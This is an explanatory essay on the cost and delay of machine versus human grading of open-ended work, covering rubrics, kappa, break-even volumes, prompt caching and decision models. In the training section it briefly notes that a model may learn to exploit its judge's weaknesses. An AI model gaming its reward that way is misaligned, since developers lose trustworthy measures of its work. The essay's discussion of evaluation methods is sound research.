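# Judging open-ended work by machine or by human: cost, delay, and how verifier costs change

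## What judging an open-ended task costs

Evaluating open-ended work means deciding how good an answer is when there is no answer key, as teachers do when they mark essays and senior lawyers do when they read a junior's memo. Language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply) now write essays, memos and research code in quantity, and developers need to know whether a new model writes them better than the last one. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, name the cost of human grading as one of the main bottlenecks. Many developers therefore use a second language model as the judge. People disagree about whether this is cheaper or more expensive than using a competent person, partly because they count different things.

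### One essay and its judges

Writing a school essay is an open-ended task because it has many acceptable answers and no answer key. The PERSUADE corpus is a collection of argumentative essays by pupils in grades 6 to 12, each scored from 1 to 6. The scores follow a rubric, a written list of criteria, adapted from the one for the SAT, the American college admission test. An essay earns a 6 if it develops an insightful point of view with well-chosen evidence, in clear order and in varied language with few errors. An essay with lapses in all of these can still earn a 4. An essay with no viable point of view, or with errors that persistently obscure its meaning, gets a 1. The rubric doesn't specify which side the pupil should take, so thousands of quite different essays could earn a 5.

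Two or three experts with roughly ten years of scoring experience scored each essay in the corpus. Lay graders are cheaper. Dev and colleagues had three administrative assistants use the same rubric after a practice round of eight questions. The third option is a machine judge (also called an autograder or LLM-as-a-judge), a language model that scores or compares answers. It receives the rubric, the essay question and the essay as text and returns a number. The instructions can be very short. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) used a prompt that told the model to act as an expert grader, gave it the scale from 1 to 6, and asked for a score and a confidence rating with no explanation. The RAND team also had its machine judge write a justification, which costs more.

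All three are verifiers. A verifier is any person, program, model or real-world trial used to decide how good an answer is. Its verdict is one judgement, either of a single answer or of a set of answers compared together.

Unlike an essay, a sum can be checked at once with a calculator, and nobody disputes the result. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) gives two more examples: computer code, which programmers check with unit tests, and mathematical proofs, which proof assistants such as Lean can check. Unit tests are small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the output with the expected one. But a test covers only the situations its writer thought of, and Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, counts it as cheap to verify that code passes a specific test but costly to verify that it fulfils its specification.

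### Why some work is hard to verify

*Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong about testing AI on software engineering, defines a fuzzy task as one that is hard to evaluate, either because its goal is unclear or because success is hard to check even when the goal is clear. Fuzzy and open-ended tasks overlap, but they are not the same. Telling a joke is open-ended because there are endless ways to be funny, but Cunningham lists "whether a joke is funny" among the things that are easy to verify, since the listener knows at once.

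Another LessWrong post, *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, objects to treating "hard to verify" as a single category and compares it to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. This matters for cost because what money buys depends on why a task is hard to verify.

Sometimes no agreed standard exists, and two rubrics can differ without either being wrong. The PERSUADE rubric counts grammar towards the score. Under a different six-point rubric for pupils' essays, reproduced in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), graders must ignore spelling, punctuation and grammar. A rubric also does not fully determine how raters score. Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, point out that raters often cannot separate substance from presentation, so a badly expressed idea looks like a weaker one. Paying for more graders makes the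 average score steadier, but it does not settle what the standard should be.

In other cases the standard is clear, but checking takes a long time. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Other work is quick to check, but only for people with rare expertise. In the RAND study, three graders with doctorates in biology scored the answers to a set of 48 biology questions, and a keen amateur might not have been able to replace them. Long hours and scarce skills both make judging more expensive fairly directly, and a machine judge could in principle save on either.

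The last difficulty is that some results take years to appear. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but only years of observation would show whether it is good for people. A clever judge, human or machine, can predict the outcome sooner, but the prediction would still need to be checked against it. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* concludes that tasks that are merely expensive to verify should become possible to automate much sooner than the rest.

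### Wei's five properties

The bison diet comes from Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (July 2025), the best-known attempt to say what makes a task verifiable. Wei, an AI researcher, was interested in training. In reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a task and a reward for the better ones shapes its later behaviour, so each attempt needs a verdict. His "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, and he lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

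1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Speed and scalability concern delay and, through it, cost. Speed is measured by latency, the time from submitting an answer to receiving its verdict, and scalability by throughput, the number of verdicts delivered per hour. Throughput can rise without latency falling. A grader who needs six minutes for an essay delivers ten verdicts an hour. Ten such graders deliver a hundred, but each pupil still waits at least six minutes. Similarly, a laboratory with enough volunteers could test fifty diets at once and would still wait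 years for the first result. More money usually increases throughput, but it reduces latency only where the work can be split up or handed to something faster.

The other three properties concern how useful a verdict is. Wei's list does not include price, but price follows from the second property whenever the verifier is paid by the hour. A machine judge can grade short essays quickly and at scale, so the remaining concerns are noise and the lack of an objective truth.

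Wei adds that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance. Checking a competition maths answer is trivial with an answer key, as is checking a program with a good set of test cases. But someone has to write the key and the tests, so the cost of judging should include that work.

### The price of one verdict

For a human verifier:

*cost per verdict = hourly wage × hours per answer × number of graders + a share of the set-up cost*

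For a machine judge:

*cost per verdict = (price per token read × tokens read + price per token written × tokens written) × repeats + tools and computers + a share of the set-up cost*

Everything before the set-up term is marginal cost, what one further verdict costs once the system is running.

A token is the unit in which language models handle text, commonly a short word or a piece of a longer one. Companies that sell access to models charge per million tokens, usually several times more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Models split text in different ways, and *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) notes that there is no unified notion of what a token is. The same essay can be more tokens for one model than for another, so listed prices are only roughly comparable.

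Suppose a company charges $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written. If a rubric and an essay together run to 2,000 tokens and the verdict, with a short justification, to 150, the reading costs 0.4 cents and the writing 0.12 cents, or about half a cent per essay. Judging the essay three times and averaging the scores costs about a cent and a half. These numbers are illustrative, but the half-cent estimate is close to the cost measured in the RAND study, where the machine judge cost about 0.4 cents an essay and a lay grader at $60 an hour cost about $6.40.

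The cost of machine judging varies considerably with its design. One method that Dev and colleagues tried sends each rubric item to the model in a separate call. The longest rubric for their biology questions had 22 items, so the model had to read the same answer 22 times, although discounts for repeated text offset some of the cost. Reasoning models generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and the buyer normally pays for those tokens too. The RAND team excluded these models, partly because of their cost and latency. If the judge has to run a program or search for sources, that adds computing costs and waiting time.

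The hourly cost of human grading varies widely with who is hired. The same RAND report puts the rate for a worker hired through an online crowd platform at about $16 an hour, including the fee, roughly a quarter of what its own lay graders cost. Experts would generally cost more than either.

Set-up cost is everything a team spends before the first usable verdict. Human graders need a rubric, some training, and often anchor papers, which are sample essays that experts have chosen to represent each score. Machine judges also need a rubric, and someone has to validate them by checking whether their scores can be trusted, usually by comparing them with expert scores. Set-up for a machine judge can therefore still include paying people to grade. Dev and colleagues state that their cost comparison assumes the expert scores already exist.

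*RubricWorld* (2026), which describes a method for improving the rubrics that machine judges use, sets aside 1,500 scored essays from a pool of 14,711 for certification alone. Those scores already existed, but a team that had to buy 1,500 of them would spend about $9,600, even at the lay rate of $6.40 each. Spread over later verdicts, that adds about ten cents to each if there are 100,000 and nearly ten dollars if there are 1,000. The machine becomes the cheaper judge at some volume between those two.

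### Agreement, and the limit that disagreeing experts set

A low price does not make up for a wrong verdict. When there is no answer key, the usual way to test a judge is to measure how often it gives the same verdict as another judge, normally a human expert. The raw percentage makes judges look better than they are, because some agreement happens by chance. More than a third of the essays in the *RubricWorld* pool have a score of 3, and most of the others have a 2 or a 4. Two graders who assigned scores at random in those proportions, without reading the essays, would still agree about 27 per cent of the time.

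Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement observed, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that could have been left over:

*kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)*

If two graders match on 60 per cent of those essays, kappa is (0.60 − 0.27) ÷ 0.73, or 0.45. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can be far lower than the raw agreement rate when nearly all the labels fall on one side. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models labelled the same answers, and in one category kappa was low even though they agreed on a high percentage of the answers.

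Essay-scoring researchers mostly use a variant, quadratic weighted kappa, because on a scale from 1 to 6 a small disagreement matters less than a large one. The measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point gap counts 1 and a three-point gap counts 9. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) explains the measure and warns that human raters, whose scores serve as the standard, also disagree with each other.

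*Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.745 between human raters on the PERSUADE essays, so even human raters do not fully agree. A machine judge that reproduced one expert's every score would agree with a second expert only as well as the first expert does. A judge with sounder views than both experts would look even worse, because each disagreement with the second expert would count as an error.

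*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a model to label what AI systems do when a user contradicts them. When labelling what became of the disputed claim, the model agreed with a human expert at a kappa of 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two human experts. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which used yes-or-no labels, the machine judge matched human annotators 86.7 per cent of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators matched one another 88.9 per cent of the time (kappa 0.76). In both cases the judge was about as consistent with people as people were with each other, which is the most that such a comparison can show.

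Comparing a machine judge with human judges is a stronger test when the humans agree with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so human disagreement would explain little of any difference between their scores and a machine judge's. Agreement can also vary within one dataset. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five human judges gave the same label to only about a quarter of the items, and the machine judge did better on items where the humans were closer to agreement.

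An average of several experts' scores is more consistent than one expert's score, and the RAND study uses combined expert scores for most of its material. But cost is proportional to the number of graders, so three experts per essay cost three times as much as one. The less clearly defined the task, the more experts a careful validation needs.

### The verdict and the rollout

So far, someone else has paid for writing the essay, but when an AI system writes it, the team evaluating the system pays for that too. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the system under evaluation. Its cost covers everything the system uses before submitting its answer, and judging costs begin after that.

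Rollout cost and judging cost can differ enormously. In one of the RAND benchmarks, an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) places an order through a supplier's programming interface, and the log of a single attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Rollout cost is the cost of producing that log, and judging cost is the cost of reading it and giving it a score from 0 to 6. Longer tasks tend to raise both costs because they produce longer logs, which the judge then has to read.

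Making the task also takes time. *Benchmarking Real Work* proposes that engineers turn jobs they have just finished into tests for AI agents, and expects that such an engineer could judge an agent's attempt in under 5 per cent of the time it took to make the task. At 5 per cent each, about twenty human verdicts take as long as making the task. A reliable machine judge would remove that recurring human work, though every new test would still need a new rollout.

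Published "evaluation costs" often combine the cost of doing a task with the cost of judging the result. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) assembled a large dataset of what it costs to run benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. When a benchmark has an answer key or a set of tests, nearly all of that cost comes from running the model on the questions, so a fall in the total mainly reflects cheaper rollouts. Combining the two costs can also make judging look more expensive than it is. If it costs $20 to run an agent on a research task and 50 cents for a machine judge to read the result, the evaluation costs $20.50, but only the 50 cents is comparable to an expert's fee for reading the same result.

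## The case that machine judging of fuzzy tasks is expensive and slow

A machine judge can grade a school essay for half a cent. The claim that machine judging is expensive and slow is more plausible for fuzzier work, such as a strategy memo, a slide deck or a research report, which an experienced colleague can sometimes assess in minutes. Nobody seems to have published the full argument in one place. Its steps come from different writers, several of whom made their point in passing or favour machine judges overall.

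The paper that comes closest to stating this case directly is *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. It studies ways of scoring AI agents that do office work on a computer. It describes using a model to grade such work against a rubric as slow and expensive for training, because each training step has to wait for a large model to finish grading. But it compares the model with small programs that test whether a file exists or a total matches, which cost very little to run. A machine judge can be far more expensive than a program and still far cheaper than a person, so this comparison alone doesn't show that machine judging is expensive relative to a competent colleague.

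### Writing the standard down

An editor can often tell within a page whether an article is worth publishing, though she may struggle to explain how. She learned the standard over years of practice, so judging another article takes only her time. A machine judge has no access to her standard unless someone writes it down or supplies examples. It can still produce a score without a rubric, but *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of machine-graded exams, found that scores are then higher and different judges agree less.

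*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a design that legal benchmarks and teaching tools have converged on since 2025. An expert writes a rubric for each task, and a model checks the answers against it. The review rates task-specific rubrics as the most effective way to bring an automatic grader into agreement with human graders. Writing them is expensive because a rubric for one legal question is of little use for the next.

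*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a test for "deep research" agents, which search the web over many steps and write a long report. One expert drafted each question and its rubric, a second reviewed them and worked with the first on revisions, and a third made the final changes. The 101 questions and 2,593 criteria took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours for each question and its rubric. The team then tested three agents, which produced 303 reports. Spread over those reports alone, the set-up took more than nine hours per report, and most people could read a report and form an opinion of it in much less time. The average falls as later agents answer the same questions.

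*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based evaluation, notes that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The survey calls the cost of expert-written rubrics prohibitive and says this is why researchers now try to generate rubrics automatically.

Generating a rubric is easiest when there is already an answer to work from. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, a top-end model turned each exam into a rubric once, and small, cheap models then gave the same scores as the most expensive ones. But those rubrics relied almost entirely on the official answer, and fuzzy tasks don't have one. *Benchmarking Real Work* proposes having a model draft the judging conditions from an engineer's finished job, but describes this step as somewhat difficult and in need of human attention. It also warns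 that strategy documents and exploratory research are poorly suited to automated rubrics and are not easy for humans to evaluate either.

### Running and validating the judge

*RubriX* (2026), which proposes a faster kind of judge, points out that a detailed rubric also makes every verdict more expensive, because the model has to reprocess the whole rubric each time.

Long answers cost more to judge. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a total cost of $130.06 for judging three research agents on 65 questions with two different machine judges, which took 5,586 verdicts on single criteria. The agent with the longest answers was the most expensive to judge. One judge cost about six times as much as the other, which works out to roughly 57 cents an answer compared with 10 cents. Both are far above the 0.4 cents an essay in the RAND study, but an expert on $60 an hour earns 57 cents in 34 seconds, so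 long answers alone do not make a machine judge more expensive than a person. Costs rise further for bigger jobs, such as the research replications in the benchmark PaperBench or the professional work in GDPval, where the judge may have many files to read.

A single score may also be unreliable. Shi and colleagues gave their judge three identical copies of one output and got scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. Averaging several runs would make the score more stable but multiply the cost. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no need for a panel of judges on exams, where the choice among small judges accounted for only 0.2 per cent of the variation in scores. Office work is probably harder to score consistently because it includes layout, charts and reasoning spread over several files.

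A person who opens a financial memo sees its charts without extra effort, but Shi and colleagues' machine judge missed them because the software that prepared the memo extracted only text and tables. The judge gave a flawless reference memo 0.5. When the team added a model that could process images, the score rose to 0.98, and the new setup also caught a chart in which an AI system had drawn a loss as a gain. Each repair of this kind adds a step and usually makes every later verdict cost more.

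Cheap programs cannot always replace more expensive judging. The same team had coding models write 603 checking programs, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. The team then falsified the most important number in the deliverable for each of 38 tasks, an error that would make the document useless in practice. None of the 38 programs failed the corrupted version. Twenty-five gave it full marks, and 13 detected the error but deducted at most 10.7 per cent. A competent person reading quickly might also have missed some of these errors, since a wrong figure can look as plausible as the right one.

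Someone also has to check the machine judge against human experts. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, two experts each graded two models' answers to 101 tasks, a total of 404 gradings, to choose a judge. Two of the three candidate judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.60, compared with 0.59), so the team could choose between those two on price. The expert labels can be reused when a new model comes out, but a different type of task needs new ones.

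Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* argues that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few for subjective tasks. Using more raters makes validation more expensive, but it also makes human judging more expensive, because the buyer then needs several opinions rather than a quick look from one colleague.

This preparation takes time as well as money. Someone who wants an opinion on a single report can get it from a colleague before anyone has finished the rubric. Once the machine judge is running, it is faster than a person, at least for short work. Dev and colleagues estimate that their best machine judge took less than a thousandth of the time that lay graders needed.

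### The break-even volume

Whether the set-up pays off depends on how many verdicts the buyer needs. Suppose the person and the machine are equally accurate. Let F be the cost of setting up the machine judge, h the cost of one human verdict and m the cost of one machine verdict. Then N human verdicts cost hN, and N machine verdicts cost F + mN. The two totals are equal when hN = F + mN, which gives:

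*N = F ÷ (h − m)*

The machine is cheaper than the person only above that number. If the human graders also need some set-up, F is the difference between the two set-up costs. If m is at least as large as h, there is no break-even point.

At the RAND study's prices of $6.38 per essay for a lay grader and $0.004 for the machine, a hypothetical set-up cost of $10,000 would be recovered after about 1,570 essays. A school that marks 200 essays a year would need nearly eight years to reach that number, while a testing company that marks 100,000 a year would reach it within a week.

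Suppose a colleague can check an answer in ten minutes, which costs $20 at $120 an hour, while a machine check costs $30 because it runs code, looks up sources and repeats the process several times. Each machine verdict then costs $10 more than the colleague's. Over 1,000 verdicts the difference is $10,000, plus the set-up cost, which no volume of work will recover. These prices are hypothetical. A $30 check costs more than 50 times as much per answer as the more expensive judge in *Autorubric*, so this case requires a very heavy machine check and a very quick human one.

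Small changes in the assumptions can move the result a long way:

| Case | F | h | m | Break-even N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, one lay grader | $10,000 | $6.38 | $0.004 | about 1,570 |
| Essay, five lay graders | $10,000 | $31.90 | $0.004 | about 310 |
| One person's glance, heavy machine check | any | $20 | $30 | never |
| Two people's glances, heavy machine check | $10,000 | $40 | $30 | 1,000 |
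| One research question, an hour's reading | $1,680 | $60 | $0.57 | about 28 |
| One research question, ten minutes' reading | $1,680 | $10 | $0.57 | about 180 |

The last two rows price the 28 hours per question from Sharma and colleagues at $60 an hour and use the more expensive *Autorubric* judge. They count answers to the same question, because each question has its own rubric. A company comparing three research agents will not reach 28 answers. A developer training a model on the question may well go past 180, since the model can attempt it repeatedly.

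It is a big assumption that the machine judges as accurately as a person. If a person had to recheck half of the machine's verdicts on the essays, the break-even volume would double to about 3,140.

### Training and the pace of AI research

Training requires thousands of verdicts, so a high price per verdict adds up. At the prices above, 100,000 verdicts cost $400 at the essay rate and $57,000 at 57 cents each. The model may also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which the developer must then fix. But at an hour each, 100,000 human verdicts would cost $6 million. High volume makes fuzzy tasks more expensive to train on than tasks a program can check, but it adds even more to the cost of human judging.

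Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that AI developers should spend about $500 or more on each reinforcement-learning task, and soon a few thousand dollars, because the computing power for a training run is so expensive that bad tasks waste more money than good tasks cost. The estimate uses prices from when xAI's Grok 4 was a current model. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The figures also cover the whole task, not just the judging. If the argument is right, good verifiers are expensive but worth the money to developers.

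AI systems also benefit from cheap checks while they work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* attributes strong results on large software projects to the AI's ability to build a set of tests and then spend a very long time improving its solution against them. An agent writing a strategy memo has no comparable tests. If much of AI research is similarly hard to judge, that could slow its automation.

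Steve Newman raised this possibility on LessWrong in April 2025, in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*. AI 2027 is a forecast in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up by a factor of 25, later 250 and eventually 2,000. Amdahl's law says that the part of a process that stays slow limits the gain for the whole:

*largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the work that stays slow*

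Newman imagines AI research as 200 activities, with AI giving little help on ten that make up at least 1 per cent of the work. The research as a whole can then go at most 100 times faster, however fast the other 190 become. He suggests that fuzzy tasks could cause this kind of delay. It isn't clear how a laboratory could rapidly improve a model's answers on a subjective task if it finds them difficult to evaluate.

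Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the forecast's milestones rule out such bottlenecks. Its "superhuman AI researcher" has to outdo human researchers even at the task that would otherwise be the bottleneck. If it is only as good as a person at that task but works 30 times faster, the task speeds up 30 times. Greenblatt accepted that creative writing is intrinsically subjective, but thought the huge amount of text on the internet could be enough to train a superhuman writer.

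Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, questioned the distinction between coding and fuzzy work. A coding job that takes months may produce something easy to test, but the intermediate steps are often vague and hard to check. He therefore did not expect AI to automate long coding jobs much earlier than fuzzier skills. Judging the intermediate work can be expensive even when the final result is easy to test.

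In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He now thought the milestones themselves might take longer to reach, because they were defined so broadly. His view depended partly on how fast progress would be on "messy" tasks and on tasks without easily verifiable rewards, which he called one of his main cruxes, though he admitted he had no strong evidence for his doubts. No one in the exchange estimated what it costs to judge a task. The discussion gives a reason to think that hard-to-judge work could delay automation, but a laboratory that relied on people for every judgment would face delays too.

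### Human taste and facts about the world

People can judge some qualities at a glance, but not others. Cunningham (2023), in *The Influence of AI on Content Moderation and Communication*, calls a property "internal" if it depends only on the content, such as whether a picture contains nudity or a text contains hate speech. An "external" property depends on a fact outside the content, such as whether a claim is true or who sent a message. In his later essay on verification, Cunningham says that verification is cheap where human judgement is the ground truth and expensive where the ground truth is in the world.

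The case for a human judge is strongest when the standard is a particular person's taste. A novelist choosing between two endings only has to read them, while a machine judge could at best predict which she will prefer. She also needs only one verdict, so the cost of setting up a machine judge can't be spread over many.

This case is weaker when work is judged by the taste of a whole population. One reader's reaction is only a sample of that taste, and a machine may predict the typical reaction quite well. Cunningham wrote in 2023 that AI was rapidly approaching human accuracy in judging the internal properties of content, and he expected platforms to employ fewer human moderators. Around that time, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 labelled content about as well as lightly trained moderators, but that experienced moderators did better than both.

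Shared standards also change. Cunningham describes how, after Facebook banned gun sales on its Marketplace, sellers listed gun cases instead, and buyers understood that a case meant a gun. When Facebook banned the cases too, sellers switched to gun stickers. Someone who knows the community understands such a listing immediately, but a machine judge may need new examples or more context. If the team has to update the judge every few months, part of F becomes a recurring cost. Cunningham thought a model could probably keep up if it kept learning from human labels, which someone would have to pay for.

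A glance is much less useful for checking external properties. A legal memo with invented citations can read as well as one with real ones, so a careful reader has to look them up. Husain (2026), in *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell*, describes the worst case, in which users have to redo the work from scratch to verify it. The human verdict then costs as much as the job itself. If the job takes a specialist eight hours at $120 an hour, the human cost per verdict, h, is $960. A machine check that costs $30 per verdict and $10,000 to set up would then break even after 11 verdicts, provided it is as accurate as the specialist.

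Husain recommends designing a product so that people can easily verify its output, and doing this before building any formal evaluation. For example, a research assistant that shows the relevant passage beside each claim would reduce some of those hours to minutes. It could also make machine judging cheaper, because the judge would read only the passages instead of the full sources.

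## The case that verifier costs will fall

People who expect machine judging to become cheap expect its set-up cost, F, its cost per verdict, m, and the waiting time all to fall. The lower F and m are, the fewer verdicts a machine judge needs to pay for itself. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, consider the cost gap between human and machine judging already large. In their example, which uses round numbers for illustration, a human judgement costs $5 and a machine judgement a cent or less, so scoring 10,000 answers costs $50,000 by hand and at most $100 by machine. Cunningham raises the possibility that language models are relatively better at refereeing papers than at writing them. If so, judging might become less of a bottleneck as models improve.

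### Cheaper tokens and repeated text

Verifier costs would fall most obviously if tokens got cheaper for a model of a given ability. This would lower marginal cost but do little for set-up costs or latency. Buyers can also save at current prices by choosing a cheaper model. OpenAI charges $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written for GPT-5.6 Luna, and ten times as much for the next model up, GPT-5.6 Terra. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had both models judge the same 5,003 cases. Terra cost about eight times as much and agreed with the human labels 2.1 percentage points more often. Most of that gain came from one set of essays. On the rest of the data, the difference was half a point, well within what chance could produce.

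Prompt caching saves money on text that every request repeats. The company that runs the model stores the processed form of the instructions and the rubric, and reuses it when the next request begins with the same words. For Terra, OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to store a text and then $0.20 instead of $2.00 each time a request reuses it, so caching saves money from the second verdict on. The half-cent essay verdict from earlier used 2,000 input tokens at $2 per million and 150 output tokens at $8. If 1,500 of the input tokens are rubric and instructions, and reuse costs a tenth of the normal price, the marginal cost of the verdict falls from 0.52 cents to 0.25. Caching can also shorten latency a little, because the model has less text to process.

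The caching discount doesn't apply to the judge's output, which can be most of the bill. When Rao and Callison-Burch used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as a judge, output, including hidden reasoning, made up 60 per cent of the cost. The discount also isn't automatic, and Gemini reported no cached tokens even though the requests repeated the same instructions thousands of times.

Batch processing gives buyers a discount for submitting many requests together and accepting later answers. DeepSeek's cheaper off-peak rates work similarly. These discounts suit a benchmark that can run overnight, but not an agent that needs a verdict before its next step.

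### Models built only to judge

A decision model only chooses among answers that the user permits, so it doesn't need a general language model's ability to write poems or computer code. It takes a record, such as an essay and its title, and a list of questions, and returns a probability for each permitted answer. It can answer every question on a rubric in one request, and it writes no explanation.

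Rao and Callison-Burch tested two of them. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, costs $0.042 per million tokens read. Decider, an open 27-billion-parameter model that Perplexity trained further, costs $0.02. Neither company charges for output. Rao and Callison-Burch work at the University of Pennsylvania, with funding from two US government research agencies, DARPA and IARPA, and declare no incentive from TypeSafe, Perplexity or their competitors. They also wrote Autorubric, the open-source software that ran the language-model judges, so they have an interest in rubric-based judging but no obvious reason to favour one kind of judge.

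The nine panels of answers came from seven public benchmarks with human labels. Each verdict covered one criterion for one answer. The language-model judges were Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' cheaper and faster ranges. Every judge read the same criteria, with no examples and no tuning. In the main runs, the language models judged one criterion per request.

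| Panel | Answers | Verdicts | Luna's cost ÷ Jev's | DeepSeek's ÷ Jev's | Gemini's ÷ Jev's | Jev correct | Language models correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | chemistry answers | 819 | 40 | 73 | 326 | 81.0% | 76.1–79.2% |
| HealthBench | health advice from chatbots | 406 | 18 | 33 | 121 | 77.1% | 70.4–79.6% |
| ELLIPSE | essays by English learners | 1,548 | 29 | 79 | 396 | 13.4% | 14.1–29.8% |
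| FED-Turn | single turns of a dialogue | 600 | 47 | 87 | 607 | 56.2% | 57.7–60.6% |
| FED-Dialogue | whole dialogues | 250 | 61 | 169 | 770 | 48.6% | 46.7–56.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | assistants' replies | 360 | 33 | 65 | 290 | 48.6% | 39.2–54.6% |
| LFQA | long answers to questions | 360 | 23 | 55 | 255 | 68.7% | 65.0–71.6% |
| USR-TC | replies on a topic | 360 | 32 | 62 | 373 | 62.0% | 58.8–65.6% |
| USR-PC | replies in a persona | 300 | 31 | 59 | 349 | 56.4% | 57.8–60.6% |

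The first two panels use yes-or-no criteria. The others mostly use scales of three to five levels, and a verdict on a scale counts as correct only if it matches the human label exactly.

Jev's 5,003 verdicts cost 6.3 cents in total, compared with $1.84 for Luna, $4.18 for DeepSeek and $20.59 for Gemini. The language models' costs relative to Jev's tend to be highest where each answer has many criteria, because a language model then rereads the answer and writes a new explanation for every criterion. When the language models judged a whole rubric at once, as Jev does, they cost 16 to 182 times as much as Jev overall, down from 29 to 325 times. Across both ways of judging, they cost 18 to 357 times as much as the Decider.

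These ratios are large partly because Jev costs almost nothing. A Gemini verdict costs about 0.4 cents, which a grader on $60 an hour earns in a quarter of a second. For all 5,003 verdicts, Gemini costs only about $20 more than Jev. The difference matters more in training, where a million verdicts at these rates would cost about $13 with Jev and $4,100 with Gemini.

Jev was also faster, finishing all nine panels in 29 seconds, while Luna took 14 minutes, Gemini 16 minutes and DeepSeek an hour and 45 minutes. The language models had more requests running at once on most panels, so Jev's lead would be larger if the number were equal. The language models took between 5 and 68 times as long as the Decider, and Perplexity's limit on requests per second accounted for most of the Decider's time.

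Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev's accuracy with a language model's 27 times, once for each model on each panel. Jev was significantly better in four comparisons and significantly worse in four. The two were within five points in another eight, and the remaining 11 were inconclusive. The Decider was significantly better in eight and significantly worse in five. So a decision model can often replace a cheap language-model judge on short texts, though an inconclusive comparison doesn't show that two judges are equally good. The longest answer on the scaled panels was 1,114 words, and none of the work being judged resembled a financial memo with charts.

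However, the cheap judges often make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident on each scaled panel, 84 in all, and compared them with the three language models' verdicts on the same items. In 96 per cent of cases the models had given the same wrong answer. If their errors were unrelated to Jev's, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. For the Decider, it was 86.5 per cent, against an expected 47.9. Some of Jev's apparent errors may not be real, because on the panels with several human raters per answer, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 items that Jev confidently got wrong.

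Combining judges in a cascade lowers marginal cost but does little for accuracy when the second judge would repeat the first one's mistakes. In a cascade, the decision model judges everything, and a language model rejudges only the cases in which the decision model had little confidence. On seven of the nine panels, a cascade starting with Jev matched the best language-model judge at less than half its cost. But even with the confidence threshold chosen after seeing the answers, no cascade using the cheaper language models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points.

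### Repeating only where it helps

Averaging several scores for each answer steadies the result but multiplies the marginal cost. Saha and colleagues point out that most of the repeats may be unnecessary, because some answers get nearly the same score every time and others don't. Their method works as follows:

1. Score every answer a few times to get a first estimate of its variance, a measure of how widely its scores spread.
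2. For each answer, divide the variance by the number of scores it has so far.
3. Spend the next verdict on the answer for which this figure is highest.
4. Update the figures and continue until the budget runs out, then report each answer's average score.

Saha and colleagues call the method ROBIN when the variances are known in advance, which makes the first step unnecessary. The more realistic version, ROBIN-HOOD, has to estimate the variances. It deliberately uses high estimates in the second step so that an answer whose first few scores agreed by luck still gets additional scores.

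Suppose there are ten answers, one with a variance of 9 and nine with a variance of 1. The method would give the first answer 18 verdicts and each of the others two, so all ten averages would be equally precise after 36 verdicts. A team that gave every answer the same number would need 18 each, or 180 in total, to make the worst average as precise. In general each answer gets a share of the budget in proportion to its variance, and apart from a factor that grows slowly with the number of answers:

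*largest error ≈ √(sum of the variances ÷ number of verdicts)*

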